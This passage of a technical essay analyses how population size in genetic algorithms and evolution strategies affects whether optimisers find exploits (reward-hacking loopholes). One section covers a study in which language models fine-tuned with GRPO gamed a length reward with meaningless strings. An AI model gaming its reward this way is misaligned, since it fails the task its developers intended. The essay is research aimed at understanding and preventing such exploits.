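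Crossover can be far more destructive, depending on where the bits lie. Suppose a 100-bit string contains a twenty-bit exploit that always wins, and crossover always happens, with a single cut and a random partner. If the twenty bits are adjacent, most cuts miss them, and the exploit leaves an average of about 1.7 intact copies per generation. If they are spread evenly along the whole string, every cut separates them, and the exploit stays intact only when the partner happens to have the missing bits. The average is then 0.2 copies, or 0.75 if only 70 percent of pairs cross over. Crossover would do less damage in a population that had already converged on most of the exploit's bits, because crossing two similar strings changes little.

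None of these averages depends on n. A larger population is more likely to produce such a fragile exploit, but no more likely to keep it. However, many genetic algorithms copy their best candidate unchanged into the next generation, or at least record the highest-scoring candidate evaluated. With either safeguard, the designer receives an exploit that outscores everything else as the result of the run even if it appears only once, so its fragility and decision probability matter little.

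### Hitchhiking

The random walk model assumes that other partitions affect a given partition only by adding noise. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) found a stronger effect in a series of experiments designed to show genetic algorithms at their best. The experiments used 64-bit strings divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earned points only when all eight of its bits were ones, and there were growing bonuses for completing neighbouring pairs of blocks, then groups of four, then the whole string. The bonuses were meant to act as stepping stones. With a population of 128, the algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string with the intermediate bonuses and 427 without them.

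The size of the reward caused this. A string with two neighbouring blocks complete scored 32, while a string with one block scored 8. The higher-scoring string's descendants filled almost the whole population within a few generations, and any zeros it had elsewhere spread with them, a process called hitchhiking. The researchers tracked the share of strings containing each block and saw other completed blocks become scarce, and sometimes vanish, as the pair spread, so the search had to find them again.

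New patterns also disappeared in this experiment, as the random walk model predicts. Very often a completed block appeared, vanished within a generation or two, and reappeared later before it combined with another. Selection was mild, and even the best string had at most 1.5 expected offspring, so a single copy could easily leave none.

Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, counted the evaluations needed to solve a simpler version, with points for the eight blocks and no bonuses. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 on average, and a hill climber needed 6,179. The hill climber held a single string, flipped one random bit at a time and kept the change unless the score fell. They also analysed an idealised algorithm that draws a fresh random string each time and saves every block it finds. By their formula, it would need about 700 evaluations.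 Most of the difference arises because each fresh string is a new chance at every missing block, whereas after a takeover hundreds of strings repeat the same failed attempt. A population of 1,000 near-copies therefore has far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of containing an exploit.

In a further experiment, Mitchell and colleagues raised the population to 2,000, slowed selection and put 24 meaningless bits between neighbouring blocks. Hitchhiking fell significantly, and the population kept copies of all eight blocks throughout each run. Because they made all three changes at once, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger population. Mitchell and Forrest write in *Fitness Landscapes* that selection must be strong enough to keep a good pattern once it is found, but slow enough that the pattern's spread doesn't wipe out good patterns elsewhere on the string.

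Because of hitchhiking, an exploit made of several parts can be lost even if every part is in the starting population. The 39 percent chance that 1,000 random strings contain both halves of a two-part, twenty-bit exploit is therefore only an upper bound on the chance that crossover assembles it from them, since one half may take over the population and eliminate the other before crossover joins them. A legitimate improvement can also eliminate a single-part exploit by spreading through the population while the exploit still has only a few copies. Once an exploit with a large fitness advantage is established, however, it spreads along with the rest of the poor solution it first appeared in, eliminating pieces of the intended solution.

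### Narrow peaks at high mutation rates

Mutation can also reverse a contest between two established patterns. In 2001 Caltech announced research by Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues on an effect they called "survival of the flattest". They studied digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. As the rate rose, the slower copier outcompeted the faster one in every pair.

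The fast copiers were on high, narrow fitness peaks, where most mutations did serious harm. The slow ones were on lower, flatter ground, where a mutated copy was usually still about as good as the original. At a high mutation rate, selection favors the programs that leave the most working copies, and the fast copiers leave fewer because most of their offspring are broken.

The same trade-off applies when a fragile exploit competes with a sturdier solution. Suppose the exploit leaves 1.5 times as many offspring but needs twenty particular bits to stay unchanged, while the solution needs only five. At mutation rate pₘ per bit, the exploit's advantage after mutation is 1.5(1 − pₘ)^15. The exploit becomes more common relative to the solution only while this exceeds 1, which requires a mutation rate below 2.7 percent. At higher rates it declines however large the population is, although a bigger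 population will keep producing new copies of it by chance.

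## With a fixed number of evaluations, does a larger population beat a longer run?

The classic sizing models leave out mutation, so in them an exploit missing from the random starting population stays missing, however long the run. Most real genetic algorithms do mutate, and every generation brings new candidates. A population of 100 that runs for 1,000 generations scores as many candidates as a population of 1,000 that runs for 100. A fair comparison of population sizes holds this total, the evaluation budget B, fixed. Otherwise the larger population also gets more evaluations. Experiments on group size in reinforcement learning can have the same problem.

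### When every candidate has the same chance

If each candidate contains the exploit with probability π, regardless of its parents, the supply formula applies to the whole run, with the total number of evaluations B in place of the population size n. For a twenty-bit exploit (π = 2^−20) and 100,000 evaluations, the chance of at least one copy is 9.1 percent, whether the run has a population of 1,000 for 100 generations or 100 for 1,000 generations. Raising the population from 100 to 1,000 while keeping 1,000 generations increases the chance to 61 percent, but only because the run then uses a million evaluations.

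Large generations waste some evaluations. *Average Drift Analysis and Population Scalability* (He and Yao, 2017) works through a two-bit problem in which every non-optimal string mutates into the best one with probability 1/4. A search that holds one string needs 4 evaluations on average. Two copies of it run in parallel need 16/7 generations on average, or about 4.6 evaluations, because both copies score a candidate in the successful generation even if one would have been enough. This waste is always less than one generation's worth of candidates, so it hardly matters for an exploit that takes a million evaluations to find.

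### What partial credit changes

The assumption of equal chances fails when children resemble their parents. If a parent has 19 of the exploit's 20 bits right and mutation flips each bit with probability 1/20, about one child in 53 completes the exploit, compared with about one random string in a million. Whether the population contains such parents depends on whether the score rewards them.

Suppose first that the exploit adds nothing to the score until all 20 bits are right. Random sampling then takes an average of 1/π = 2^20 = 1,048,576 candidates. Mutation does no better, because the single-flip hill climber of Mitchell and colleagues moves at random when partial matches don't raise the score. For a single eight-bit block, they give an average of 301.2 evaluations, which is more than 2^8 = 256 because the climber sometimes returns to strings it has already tried. The same kind of calculation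 for 20 bits gives about 1.11 million.

Now suppose each correct bit raises the score. With i bits still wrong, a random single flip corrects one of them with probability i/20, so the next improvement takes 20/i evaluations on average. Even if all 20 bits start out wrong, these waits add up to 20 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20), or about 72 evaluations.

Mutation more commonly flips each bit independently, here with probability 1/20. A child is certain to be an improvement if exactly one wrong bit flips and the other 19 bits stay unchanged, which has probability i/20 × (19/20)^19, or about i/53. The waits now add up to at most 53 × 3.6, or about 191 evaluations. The exploit has the same 20 bits and the same π under random sampling, but the search finds it more than 5,000 times faster.

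Even a little partial credit greatly reduces the number of evaluations needed to find an exploit. By the formula that Mitchell and colleagues derive for their hill climber, a 20-bit exploit takes about 3,500 evaluations if it is rewarded in two groups of ten bits, and about 310 if it is rewarded in four groups of five. If it earned nothing until all 20 bits were right, it would take about 300 times as many evaluations as with two groups. Extra candidates multiply the chance of success at most in proportion to their number, while splitting a k-bit block in half cuts the expected evaluations from about 2^k to something close to 2^(k/2). For a designer worried about a particular loophole, whether half of it earns any points usually matters more than whether the population is 100 or 1,000.

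### Many children or many generations

With partial credit, how a run divides its budget begins to matter, and small generations are generally better. Consider a search that keeps one parent, makes λ mutated children, and replaces the parent with the best child unless that child is worse. If each child has a small probability q of being an improvement, a generation produces an improvement with probability close to λq. The search therefore needs about λ times fewer generations than it would with one child per generation, but the same number of evaluations. *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) notes that, by this common argument, making more children reduces only the number of generations.

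When q is large, the extra children are wasted. Suppose ten of the 20 exploit bits are wrong, each correct bit earns credit, and every child differs from its parent by one flip. With 100 children per generation, about 50 of the first generation are improvements, but the search keeps only one. It needs about ten generations, or 1,000 evaluations, to correct all ten bits, while a search that makes one child at a time needs about 59 evaluations. This waste doesn't occur with an all-or-nothing exploit, because even 10,000 children will almost never include two copies of it. So the easier an exploit is to reach step by step, the more evaluations a large population wastes.

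For long strings, *The (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rate* (2017) gives the number of generations needed to get every bit right, when each correct bit earns one point, as of order

(L log L)/λ + (L log log λ)/(log λ).

Multiplying this by λ gives the number of evaluations. The first term becomes L log L, which doesn't depend on λ, and the second grows almost in proportion to λ. The total therefore stays at the same order until λ reaches a cut-off, then rises. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) describes this pattern as typical of this algorithm.

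Having too few children can also make the search fail if the algorithm discards its parents every generation. Mutation that flips each of L bits with probability 1/L leaves a string unchanged about 37 percent of the time, or 1/e. A parent therefore needs about 2.72 children (e) to leave one exact copy of itself on average. *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA* (2019) reports that below this ratio, the expected number of evaluations grows exponentially with the length of the string, even when every correct bit earns a point. With 100 parents, the threshold is about 272 children. Below it, the search keeps losing its best strings, and no realistic number of extra generations makes up for that. Adding parents and children in the same proportion doesn't help, because the threshold depends on the number of children per parent.

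### Population scalability

He and Yao offer a general measure for comparing population sizes, which they call population scalability. It is the expected number of generations for a search with one parent and one child, divided by the expected number for a larger population with the same mutation operator and starting string. If the larger population scores λ children per generation, a value above 1 means it saves generations, and a value above λ means it saves evaluations. A population that scores 100 children per generation and finishes in one-thirtieth as many generations has a scalability of 30, but it uses more than three times as many evaluations.

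A larger population provably can't reduce the number of evaluations needed when a higher score always means a shorter expected time to the optimum and the algorithm always keeps its best candidate. Under these conditions, λ children are at most λ times as likely to make a given improvement as one child. The twenty-bit exploit with credit for each bit meets the condition on scores. Keeping more parents while making only one child per generation can even increase the number of generations needed, because the algorithm sometimes mutates a parent that isn't its best.

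A larger population can save evaluations when the score is a poor guide. One of He and Yao's examples is a string of 1,000 bits for which all zeros and all ones are equally good. Mutation starts either adding or removing ones at random, then continues in that direction. The search starts with 998 ones, so all ones is 2 steps away and all zeros is 998, and the first step of the short route scores higher. With one child per generation, the search takes each route half the time and needs 500 evaluations on average. With five children, at least one starts down the short route in 31 cases out of 32, and selection keeps that child. The average falls to 33 generations, or about 166 evaluations.

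In a companion example, the search starts with two ones. The short route now removes them, but the first step of the long route scores higher. Producing five children per generation makes the search more likely to find that first step, and the average rises from 500 generations to 967. The larger population therefore needs both more generations and more evaluations.

Their last case is a trap, a string with the second-highest score from which the optimum is harder to reach than from any other string. A search that never accepts a lower score has to jump straight from the trap to the optimum. A population can instead keep its best string while also holding a lower-scoring one that is closer to the goal. He and Yao prove that this saves evaluations as long as the population is smaller than

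AC/((A + C)D),

where A is the chance that mutation turns the trap into some lower-scoring string, C is the smallest chance that a lower-scoring string mutates into the optimum, and D is the chance of the direct jump. If A is 0.6, C is one in 10,000 and D is one in a million, every population from 2 to about 99 saves evaluations. The rarer the direct jump, the larger the population can usefully be. This result requires a selection rule that deliberately keeps a lower-scoring string. It also depends on the benchmark. In the two-bit problem, which is a trap too, the one-string search already accepted worse strings, so adding a second copy only raised the cost.

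### Exploits that need two or more changes

An exploit may require several changes that leave the score unchanged, or lower it, until the last one is in place. Biologists call evolving such a combination crossing a fitness plateau or a fitness valley. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) calculates how long this takes in a population that mutates but doesn't recombine.

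In the simplest case, a candidate acquires a first change with probability u₁ per generation, and a candidate that already has the first acquires a second with probability u₂ per generation. The first change alone lowers fitness by c, which may be zero. The two together give a fitness advantage b, which is also roughly the chance that a single copy of the pair survives and spreads.

If the first change is neutral, most of its lineages die out within a few generations. About one in T lasts for T generations, and by then it has grown to about T candidates. It has produced about T² candidates in total, each of which could acquire the second change. A lineage is likely to succeed once T² reaches 1/(u₂b), so the chance that a new lineage lasts that long is about √(u₂b). New lineages arise nu₁ times per generation, which makes the expected wait 1/(nu₁√(u₂b)) generations.

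A harmful first change limits its lineages to about 1/c candidates and lowers the chance of success to u₂b/c. In a small population, a neutral first change can drift until every candidate has it. The wait for this is about 1/u₁ generations at any population size, because a larger population produces more such changes but each is proportionally less likely to spread to all candidates.

The table gives the main results. The last column isn't in the paper; it multiplies the generations by n.

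| First change | Population size | Expected generations | Expected evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | below 1/√(u₂b) | about 1/u₁ | n/u₁ |
| Neutral | between 1/√(u₂b) and 1/u₁ | 1/(nu₁√(u₂b)) | 1/(u₁√(u₂b)) |
| Neutral | above 1/u₁ | √(1.57/(nu₁u₂b)) | √(1.57n/(u₁u₂b)) |
| Harmful | too large for the first change to spread to everyone | c/(nu₁u₂b) | c/(u₁u₂b) |

Weissman and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations, with 500 runs at each setting, and found close agreement. The largest discrepancy, about 30 percent, occurred when nu₁ was near 1.

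A larger population usually shortens the wait in generations, but it doesn't reduce the number of evaluations in any of these rows. Doubling both mutation rates does reduce the number of evaluations, by a factor of 2.8 in the middle neutral range and by a factor of 4 when the first change is harmful, provided that the higher rates don't break the finished exploit.

For example, suppose each change has probability 1 in 100,000, the pair gives a 10 percent fitness advantage, and the harmful version of the first change reduces fitness by 2 percent. The figures for the smallest population include the wait for the second change, which the table of formulas omits.

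| Population size (n) | Neutral: generations | Neutral: evaluations | Harmful: generations | Harmful: evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million | 325,000 | 32 million |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 200,000 | 2 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 400 million | 2,000 | 2 billion |

The small population does well at crossing the valley because selection is less effective when there are fewer candidates. A 2 percent disadvantage matters little among 100 candidates, so chance can still spread the harmful change to all of them, whereas selection almost always removes it from a population of 10,000.

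Many genetic algorithms select much more harshly than this model. When candidates compete in pairs and the higher score always wins, a harmful first change in an otherwise uniform population leaves no copies. Both changes must then occur together in the same candidate, which has a probability of u₁u₂, or one in 10 billion. This is again the case of equal chances, where only B matters. Neutral first changes can still survive because ties are broken at random, so harsh selection makes it much harder to cross valleys than plateaus.

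If all the intermediate steps to an exploit are neutral, requiring a third change multiplies the chance that a first change leads to the exploit by (u/b)^(1/4), where u is the common mutation rate. With the numbers above, that is a factor of 1/10 rather than 1/100,000. This applies only if the population exceeds about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for two changes. Weissman and colleagues describe such thresholds as the sizes at which a population begins to "see" one step further. If the intermediate steps are harmful, the third change lowers the chance by a factor of 2,000.

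Search time also depends on the number of exploits within reach. If one harmful first change opens the way to M equally good exploits, the search finds one of them M times as fast as it would if there were only one. If the first change is neutral, the search is only √M times as fast, because a lineage lucky enough to grow large would probably have found an exploit even if there were only one.

These waiting times assume that no ordinary improvement takes over the population first. Ochs and Desai (2015) found in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* that when an uphill route is also available, the chance of crossing the valley instead can both rise and fall as the population grows.

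### One large population or many restarts

A designer with a fixed budget can also divide it among several independent runs. For an exploit that is a single block, this makes almost no difference to the supply, because ten random populations of 100 contain as many candidates as one population of 1,000. Selection hardly changes the comparison if the exploit has a clear advantage. If a ten-bit exploit wins 75 percent of its contests, the probability that at least one of ten runs of 100 succeeds is 48 percent, the same as for one population of 1,000.

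Restarts are worse when crossover has to join pieces from different strings. For the twenty-bit exploit in two halves, splitting a random population of 1,000 into ten of 100 cuts the chance that at least one population contains both halves from 39 percent to about 8 percent, because crossover can't combine halves found in separate runs. Mutation narrows this gap by giving each run more opportunities to find the missing half.

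Independent restarts are better when a single population tends to take the wrong route. In He and Yao's example with two ones, a search that makes five children per generation takes 967 generations on average. Five separate searches with one child each use the same number of evaluations per generation, but the first to finish takes an average of 33 generations, because only one of them has to avoid the step onto the wrong route.

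Splitting a population can also speed up the crossing of a fitness valley. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, show that for equal groups with some migration between them, the speedup is significant only if each group is small enough for the intermediate change to spread through all of it by chance. Groups of 100 meet this condition in the worked example. The formulas of Weissman and colleagues predict that, with 100 such groups and no migration, the first group crosses the harmful valley after about 7,700 generations, compared with 200,000 for a single population of 10,000. The gain is much smaller on the neutral plateau, where the first crossing takes about 4,400 generations instead of 10,000.

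## When does a larger population make a narrow peak harder to find?

In He and Yao's example with two ones, the larger population was slower because it was more likely to start in the wrong direction. The same can happen when a function has a high, narrow peak and a lower, broader one. *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2012) proves this for a function called TrapZeros, on which a single candidate often reaches the narrow peak and a large population almost never does.

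### One string against a hundred

TrapZeros scores a string of L bits by how it begins. These are the rules for L = 100:

| How the string begins | Score |
|---|---|
| At least 23 ones | 300 plus the number of leading ones |
| `00` | 200 plus the number of leading zeros |
| `11`, but fewer than 23 ones | 100 plus the number of leading ones |
| `10` | 1 |
| `01` | 0 |

The threshold of 23 comes from the formula ln²L + 2. The all-ones string scores highest, at 400, and the all-zeros string scores 300. A quarter of random strings begin `00`, and each extra leading zero adds a point, so the lower peak is easy to reach. Suppose that the designer wants all zeros and that the large bonus for 23 leading ones is a bug.

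Chen and colleagues analysed an algorithm without crossover. Each of the n strings produces one child, a copy in which each bit flips with probability 1/L. The best n of the 2n parents and children survive.

With n = 1, a string that begins `11` can climb to the exploit step by step, because each extra leading one adds a point. Reaching 23 ones takes about 1,200 generations. The climb fails if a child's first two bits both flip, because that child begins `00` and outscores its parent. This happens in only one of every 10,000 children, so the climb succeeds about 89 percent of the time. Half of all runs start this climb, since a string that begins `10` or `01` is equally likely to become `11` or `00` first. Overall, a lone string finds the exploit in about 44 percent of runs.

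In a population of 100, about 25 strings begin `00` and 25 begin `11`. Every `00` string outscores every `11` string that has fewer than 23 leading ones. Nearly all children of `00` strings also begin `00`, so the number of these strings rises from 25 to about 50 in one generation and to nearly 100 in two. The `11` strings disappear long before any is likely to reach 23 leading ones. Selection then favors strings with more leading zeros, and the population can reach the exploit only through a single mutation that turns all the missing bits into ones. For a child of the all-zeros string, the chance of this is about one in 10^46.

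This arithmetic for L = 100 is not in the paper, which proves the general pattern as L grows:

- **n = 1:** the search finds the narrow peak within a number of generations of order L², with a probability of at least 1/4 minus a term that shrinks as L grows.
- **n = O(ln L), meaning at most of order ln L:** the probability is still at least one over some polynomial in L, because all n strings begin `11` with probability 4^−n.
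- **n = Ω(L/ln L), meaning at least of order L/ln L:** for any population of polynomial size, the chance of success in a polynomial number of generations shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/L.

### Would a large population contain the exploit from the start?

A population has two main ways to find the narrow peak. Either no starting string begins with `00`, which leaves the climb open, or some starting string already has 23 leading ones and so outscores everything on the broad peak. Only about one random string in 8.4 million has 23 leading ones, so the second way is likely only in a very large population.

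| Population size (n) | Chance that no starting string begins `00` | Chance that a starting string has 23 leading ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 0.00006% | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 1.2% |
| 10,000,000 | practically 0 | 70% |

Success is least likely at around 50 strings. Above that size, the supply formula applies and a larger population helps again, but it takes a few million strings to match the 44 percent success rate of a single string. This is harder with longer strings. At L = 1,000, the threshold is about 50 leading ones, and only roughly one random string in a quadrillion has that many.

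Splitting a population of ten into ten separate searches with one string each raises the chance of finding the exploit from about 5 percent to 99.7 percent.

The result covers one algorithm on one function designed to mislead. Chen and colleagues suggest that crossover or larger mutation steps might let a trapped population reach the narrow peak. A selection rule that keeps some lower-scoring strings could also protect the `11` strings while they climb. A large population protects the designer only if the exploit is on the narrow peak. If the exploit were all zeros and the intended solution all ones, the same takeover would lead the population to the exploit. This case may be common, since loopholes are often simpler than intended solutions.

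### When an uphill step competes with a valley

A population trapped on TrapZeros has to change many bits at once to escape. Ochs and Desai studied a milder competition, in which the higher peak is only two changes away. Their population can either acquire an uphill change, which raises fitness immediately, or cross a fitness valley by acquiring a harmful or neutral change and then a second change that makes the pair fitter than the uphill change. It can't do both, and the run ends when either the uphill change or the pair has spread through the whole population.

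The table applies their formulas to the valley from the previous section. Each change has probability 1 in 100,000. The first change alone reduces fitness by 2 percent, and the two together give a 10 percent advantage. The competing uphill change is equally likely and gives a 1 percent advantage.

| Population size (n) | Chance of crossing the valley |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |
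| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 47% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99% |

In the smallest populations, each change either spreads through the whole population or disappears before the next one arises, which Ochs and Desai call sequential fixation. Chance matters more than selection in these populations, and 33 percent is about what we would get if none of the changes affected fitness. As the population grows, selection becomes more effective, so crossings become rarer.

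Above about 150 candidates in this example, the second change usually arises while the first is still rare, which is called stochastic tunnelling. Successful pairs and successful uphill changes both arise in proportion to n, so at first a larger population hardly alters the odds of about 200 to 1 in favour of the uphill change. But an uphill change takes time to spread, and a larger population makes it more likely that a successful pair arises in the meantime and overtakes it.

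Above about 100,000 candidates, the population always contains some with each of the two possible first changes, and only the appearance of a candidate with both is random. In this regime, called semi-deterministic tunnelling, a population of size n has a 1 − exp(−2nΓ) chance of crossing the valley, where Γ combines the mutation rates and fitness effects. Here Γ is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, so a population of 1.1 million crosses half the time.

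Ochs and Desai ran 1,000 simulations at each setting and found the same fall and rise. *Phenotypic Switching Can Speed up Microbial Evolution* reports that the mean time to adapt in simulated microbes also depends non-monotonically on population size.

The uphill change nearly always wins in populations of a few hundred to tens of thousands, which are common sizes in genetic algorithms. The population size at which crossings become likely again depends heavily on the width of the valley. If both routes start with one more harmful change of the same kind, the population needed for an even chance rises from 1.1 million to about 2.2 billion.

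### Averaging over perturbed copies

In these examples, selection favours individual candidates. Evolution strategies, at least in the form now common in machine learning, instead use the population to adjust a single list of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. In each generation, the algorithm in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) makes n copies of the list, adds random noise of scale σ to each, and scores them. It then moves the original parameters by a weighted sum of the noise, giving more weight to higher-scoring copies, and discards the copies.

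This procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the average score of the perturbed copies, which Salimans and colleagues describe as a "Gaussian-blurred" version of the original score. Even a copy with an extraordinary score only shifts the parameters somewhat toward its own, whereas a genetic algorithm can adopt its best candidate outright.

Averaging lowers a narrow peak much more than a broad one, as an example with one parameter, x, shows. Suppose the score follows a broad bell curve with a width of 10, which has a height of 1 at x = 0 and falls to 0.61 at x = 10. An exploit at x = 10 adds a second bell curve with a height of 5 and a width of 0.01, so it raises the score only within a few hundredths of x = 10. Averaging over a normal distribution with standard deviation σ multiplies the height of a bell curve of width w by w/√(w² + σ²). With σ = 1, the broad peak keeps 99.5 percent of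 its height, while the exploit shrinks from 5 points to 0.05.

When the search is at x = 9, the exploit adds an upward slope of 0.030 toward x = 10 to the averaged curve, but the hill adds an upward slope of 0.059 in the opposite direction. The average score therefore rises away from the exploit.

More copies measure this slope more accurately. If the algorithm measures scores relative to their average, the sampling error is about 0.06 with 30 copies, twice the net slope, so many steps go the wrong way. With 3,000 copies, the error is about 0.006, and nearly every step leads away from the exploit. More copies would instead help a genetic algorithm that keeps its best candidate find the exploit. About 1.1 percent of the copies score higher than the top of the hill, so the chance of finding at least one of these is 28 percent with 30 copies and almost 100 percent with 3,000.

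The protection depends on three conditions:

- **The exploit must be narrow compared with σ.** Reducing σ to 0.1 leaves the exploit with an average height of 0.5, enough to make it the highest point on the averaged curve. If an exploit requires precise values of many parameters, averaging shrinks it further. A peak half as wide as σ in each of ten parameters keeps only 0.03 percent of its height.
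- **The payoff must not be too large.** An exploit worth 50 points would still be the highest point on the averaged curve at σ = 1. Salimans and colleagues replace scores with ranks, which removes the influence of such outliers.
- **Something else must offer a stronger slope.** On flat ground, the exploit's slope of 0.030 would be the only one, and a larger population would follow it more reliably.

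So averaging doesn't always prevent exploits, and an evolution strategy did find a scoring bug in the Atari game Q\*bert.

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested how σ affects search on simple two-dimensional landscapes. On one landscape, the score rises along a path that gets steadily narrower. With σ = 0.12, the search stopped partway because too many copies fell off the path, and with smaller values it got further. On another, a series of small peaks lies on the way to the highest area. A search with σ = 0.16 passed over the small peaks, while one with σ = 0.002 got stuck on the first.

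They also compared networks that controlled a simulated walking robot, ten each from an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and the reinforcement learning method TRPO. When they added noise with σ = 0.02 to the weights, the evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The evolution strategy and the genetic algorithm had similar population sizes, 10,000 and 12,501, so size alone does not explain the difference. The result resembles survival of the flattest, except that an evolution strategy directly maximises the average score of perturbed copies.

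### Fewer hacks in a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report that an evolution strategy was less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer was in length to the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of the right length scored just as well. They used only two training prompts, one of which was "Solve: 3 + 5 =".

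The comparison method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The group size and the evolution strategy's population size were both 30. Each setting ran for 1,000 iterations with four random seeds.

GRPO can include a penalty, β, for moving away from the original model's behaviour. With β at 0 or 0.01, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking at the higher values of β in the main comparison, or with the evolution strategy, which had no such penalty.

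| Method | Setting | Mean reward | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | No |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | No |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | No |

The evolution strategy's rewards were at least as high as those of the GRPO settings that hacked, so weaker optimisation alone does not explain why it avoided hacking. But it had only twelve runs, including those at a third noise scale, and twelve runs without hacking are compatible with a true hacking rate of up to 22 percent. All twelve used a population of 30, so the experiment does not show what a larger population would do.

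### Does averaging explain the result?

Qiu and colleagues argue that a hacked solution is usually surrounded by poor ones, so averaging over its neighbors makes it unattractive. They also propose that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward landscape, though they say this hypothesis still lacks direct evidence.

Their result has at least one other possible explanation. GRPO samples each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, so a rare symbol can appear by chance, earn a high reward and become more likely. In the evolution strategy, each perturbed copy of the model always picked its most probable token, so a meaningless symbol could appear only if the noise in the weights made it the most probable. The two methods scored the same number of answers, but the exploit probability, π, may have been much lower for the evolution strategy. If so, the exploit was missing because no copy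 produced it, not because averaging hid it. Qiu and colleagues mention that token-by-token sampling makes a single hacking action more likely.

Reinforcement learning may also concentrate probability more strongly on whatever scores well. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared it with evolution strategies on mathematics problems, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. When many answers were drawn per problem, the models trained with evolution strategies were more likely to produce at least one correct answer, which suggests that they kept a wider range of answers. If so, GRPO could more easily turn an occasional meaningless answer into a frequent one, whether or not the exploit occupied a narrow peak in the space of weights.

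Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with both GRPO and an evolution strategy, again with a population of 30, and found that most of the evolution strategy's movement through weight space was a random walk. The expected squared length of that walk is α²Td/n, where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of parameters and n the population size. For 100 steps on the first task, this formula predicts a distance of about 87, almost exactly what they measured. GRPO moved the weights a distance of only 1.

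Thirty copies therefore give a very noisy estimate of the slope of the average in 4 billion dimensions. The search still works because random movement in most directions barely affects performance on the task. By the same formula, a population of 3,000 would cut the random distance tenfold.

Some of their findings fit the idea that evolution strategies settle on broader peaks. Accuracy rose and fell over a much shorter distance along GRPO's direction of change than along the evolution strategy's. But models partway between the two solutions performed about as well as either, so the two methods had not reached separate peaks. The tasks also weren't designed to reveal reward hacking.

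The evolution strategy also does not always stay closer to the original model. Qiu and colleagues found that it did on the conciseness task, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same answers. But when Hoy and colleagues trained on several tasks in sequence, training on mathematics shifted the answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats of KL divergence with the evolution strategy and by 0.01 nats with GRPO.

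Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, examined population size but did not measure reward hacking. Their n is the number of pairs of copies perturbed in opposite directions. A larger n leaves the expected step unchanged and reduces its variance in proportion to 1/n. If the total number of pairs is fixed and the step size grows in proportion to n, the expected total movement and its random spread are the same for every n, at least for smooth rewards and small movements. On this account, a larger population doesn't by itself make an evolution strategy more likely to pursue a narrow exploit.

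When each answer is either right or wrong, a pair often ties and provides no information. If a pair ties with probability q, all n pairs tie with probability q^n, which has the same form as the supply formula. In one setting q was 0.19, so two pairs would both tie only 3.6 percent of the time, but training with two pairs still collapsed.

Cho and Han traced the collapse to normalisation, which rescales each generation's scores to a standard spread. With only two pairs, this turns any difference, however small, into a full-sized step. When they switched normalisation off, accuracy no longer collapsed. Normalisation also limits the influence of a single very high score, which can be at most √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, or about 5.4 for a population of 30. Qiu and colleagues normalised their scores this way, so an exploit with an enormous payoff would have had limited influence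 in their experiment even without averaging.

A more direct test would be to make many copies of a model that GRPO has already trained to hack, add independent noise with σ = 0.001 to each copy's weights, and count how many still hack. If most do, the exploit is too broad for averaging to have hidden it. If almost none do, the averaging explanation becomes much more plausible, and repeating the training with several values of n and σ would show whether n or σ matters.

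## How rare were the exploits recorded in artificial evolution?

The sizing formulas require a value for π, but nobody has measured it for most real fitness functions. The collection by Lehman and colleagues is the natural place to look for evidence because it records exploits that researchers encountered. It gives some idea of how quickly exploits appeared, but much less of how often they did. The estimates of π in this section are new calculations, not figures from the papers.

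### What the collection leaves out

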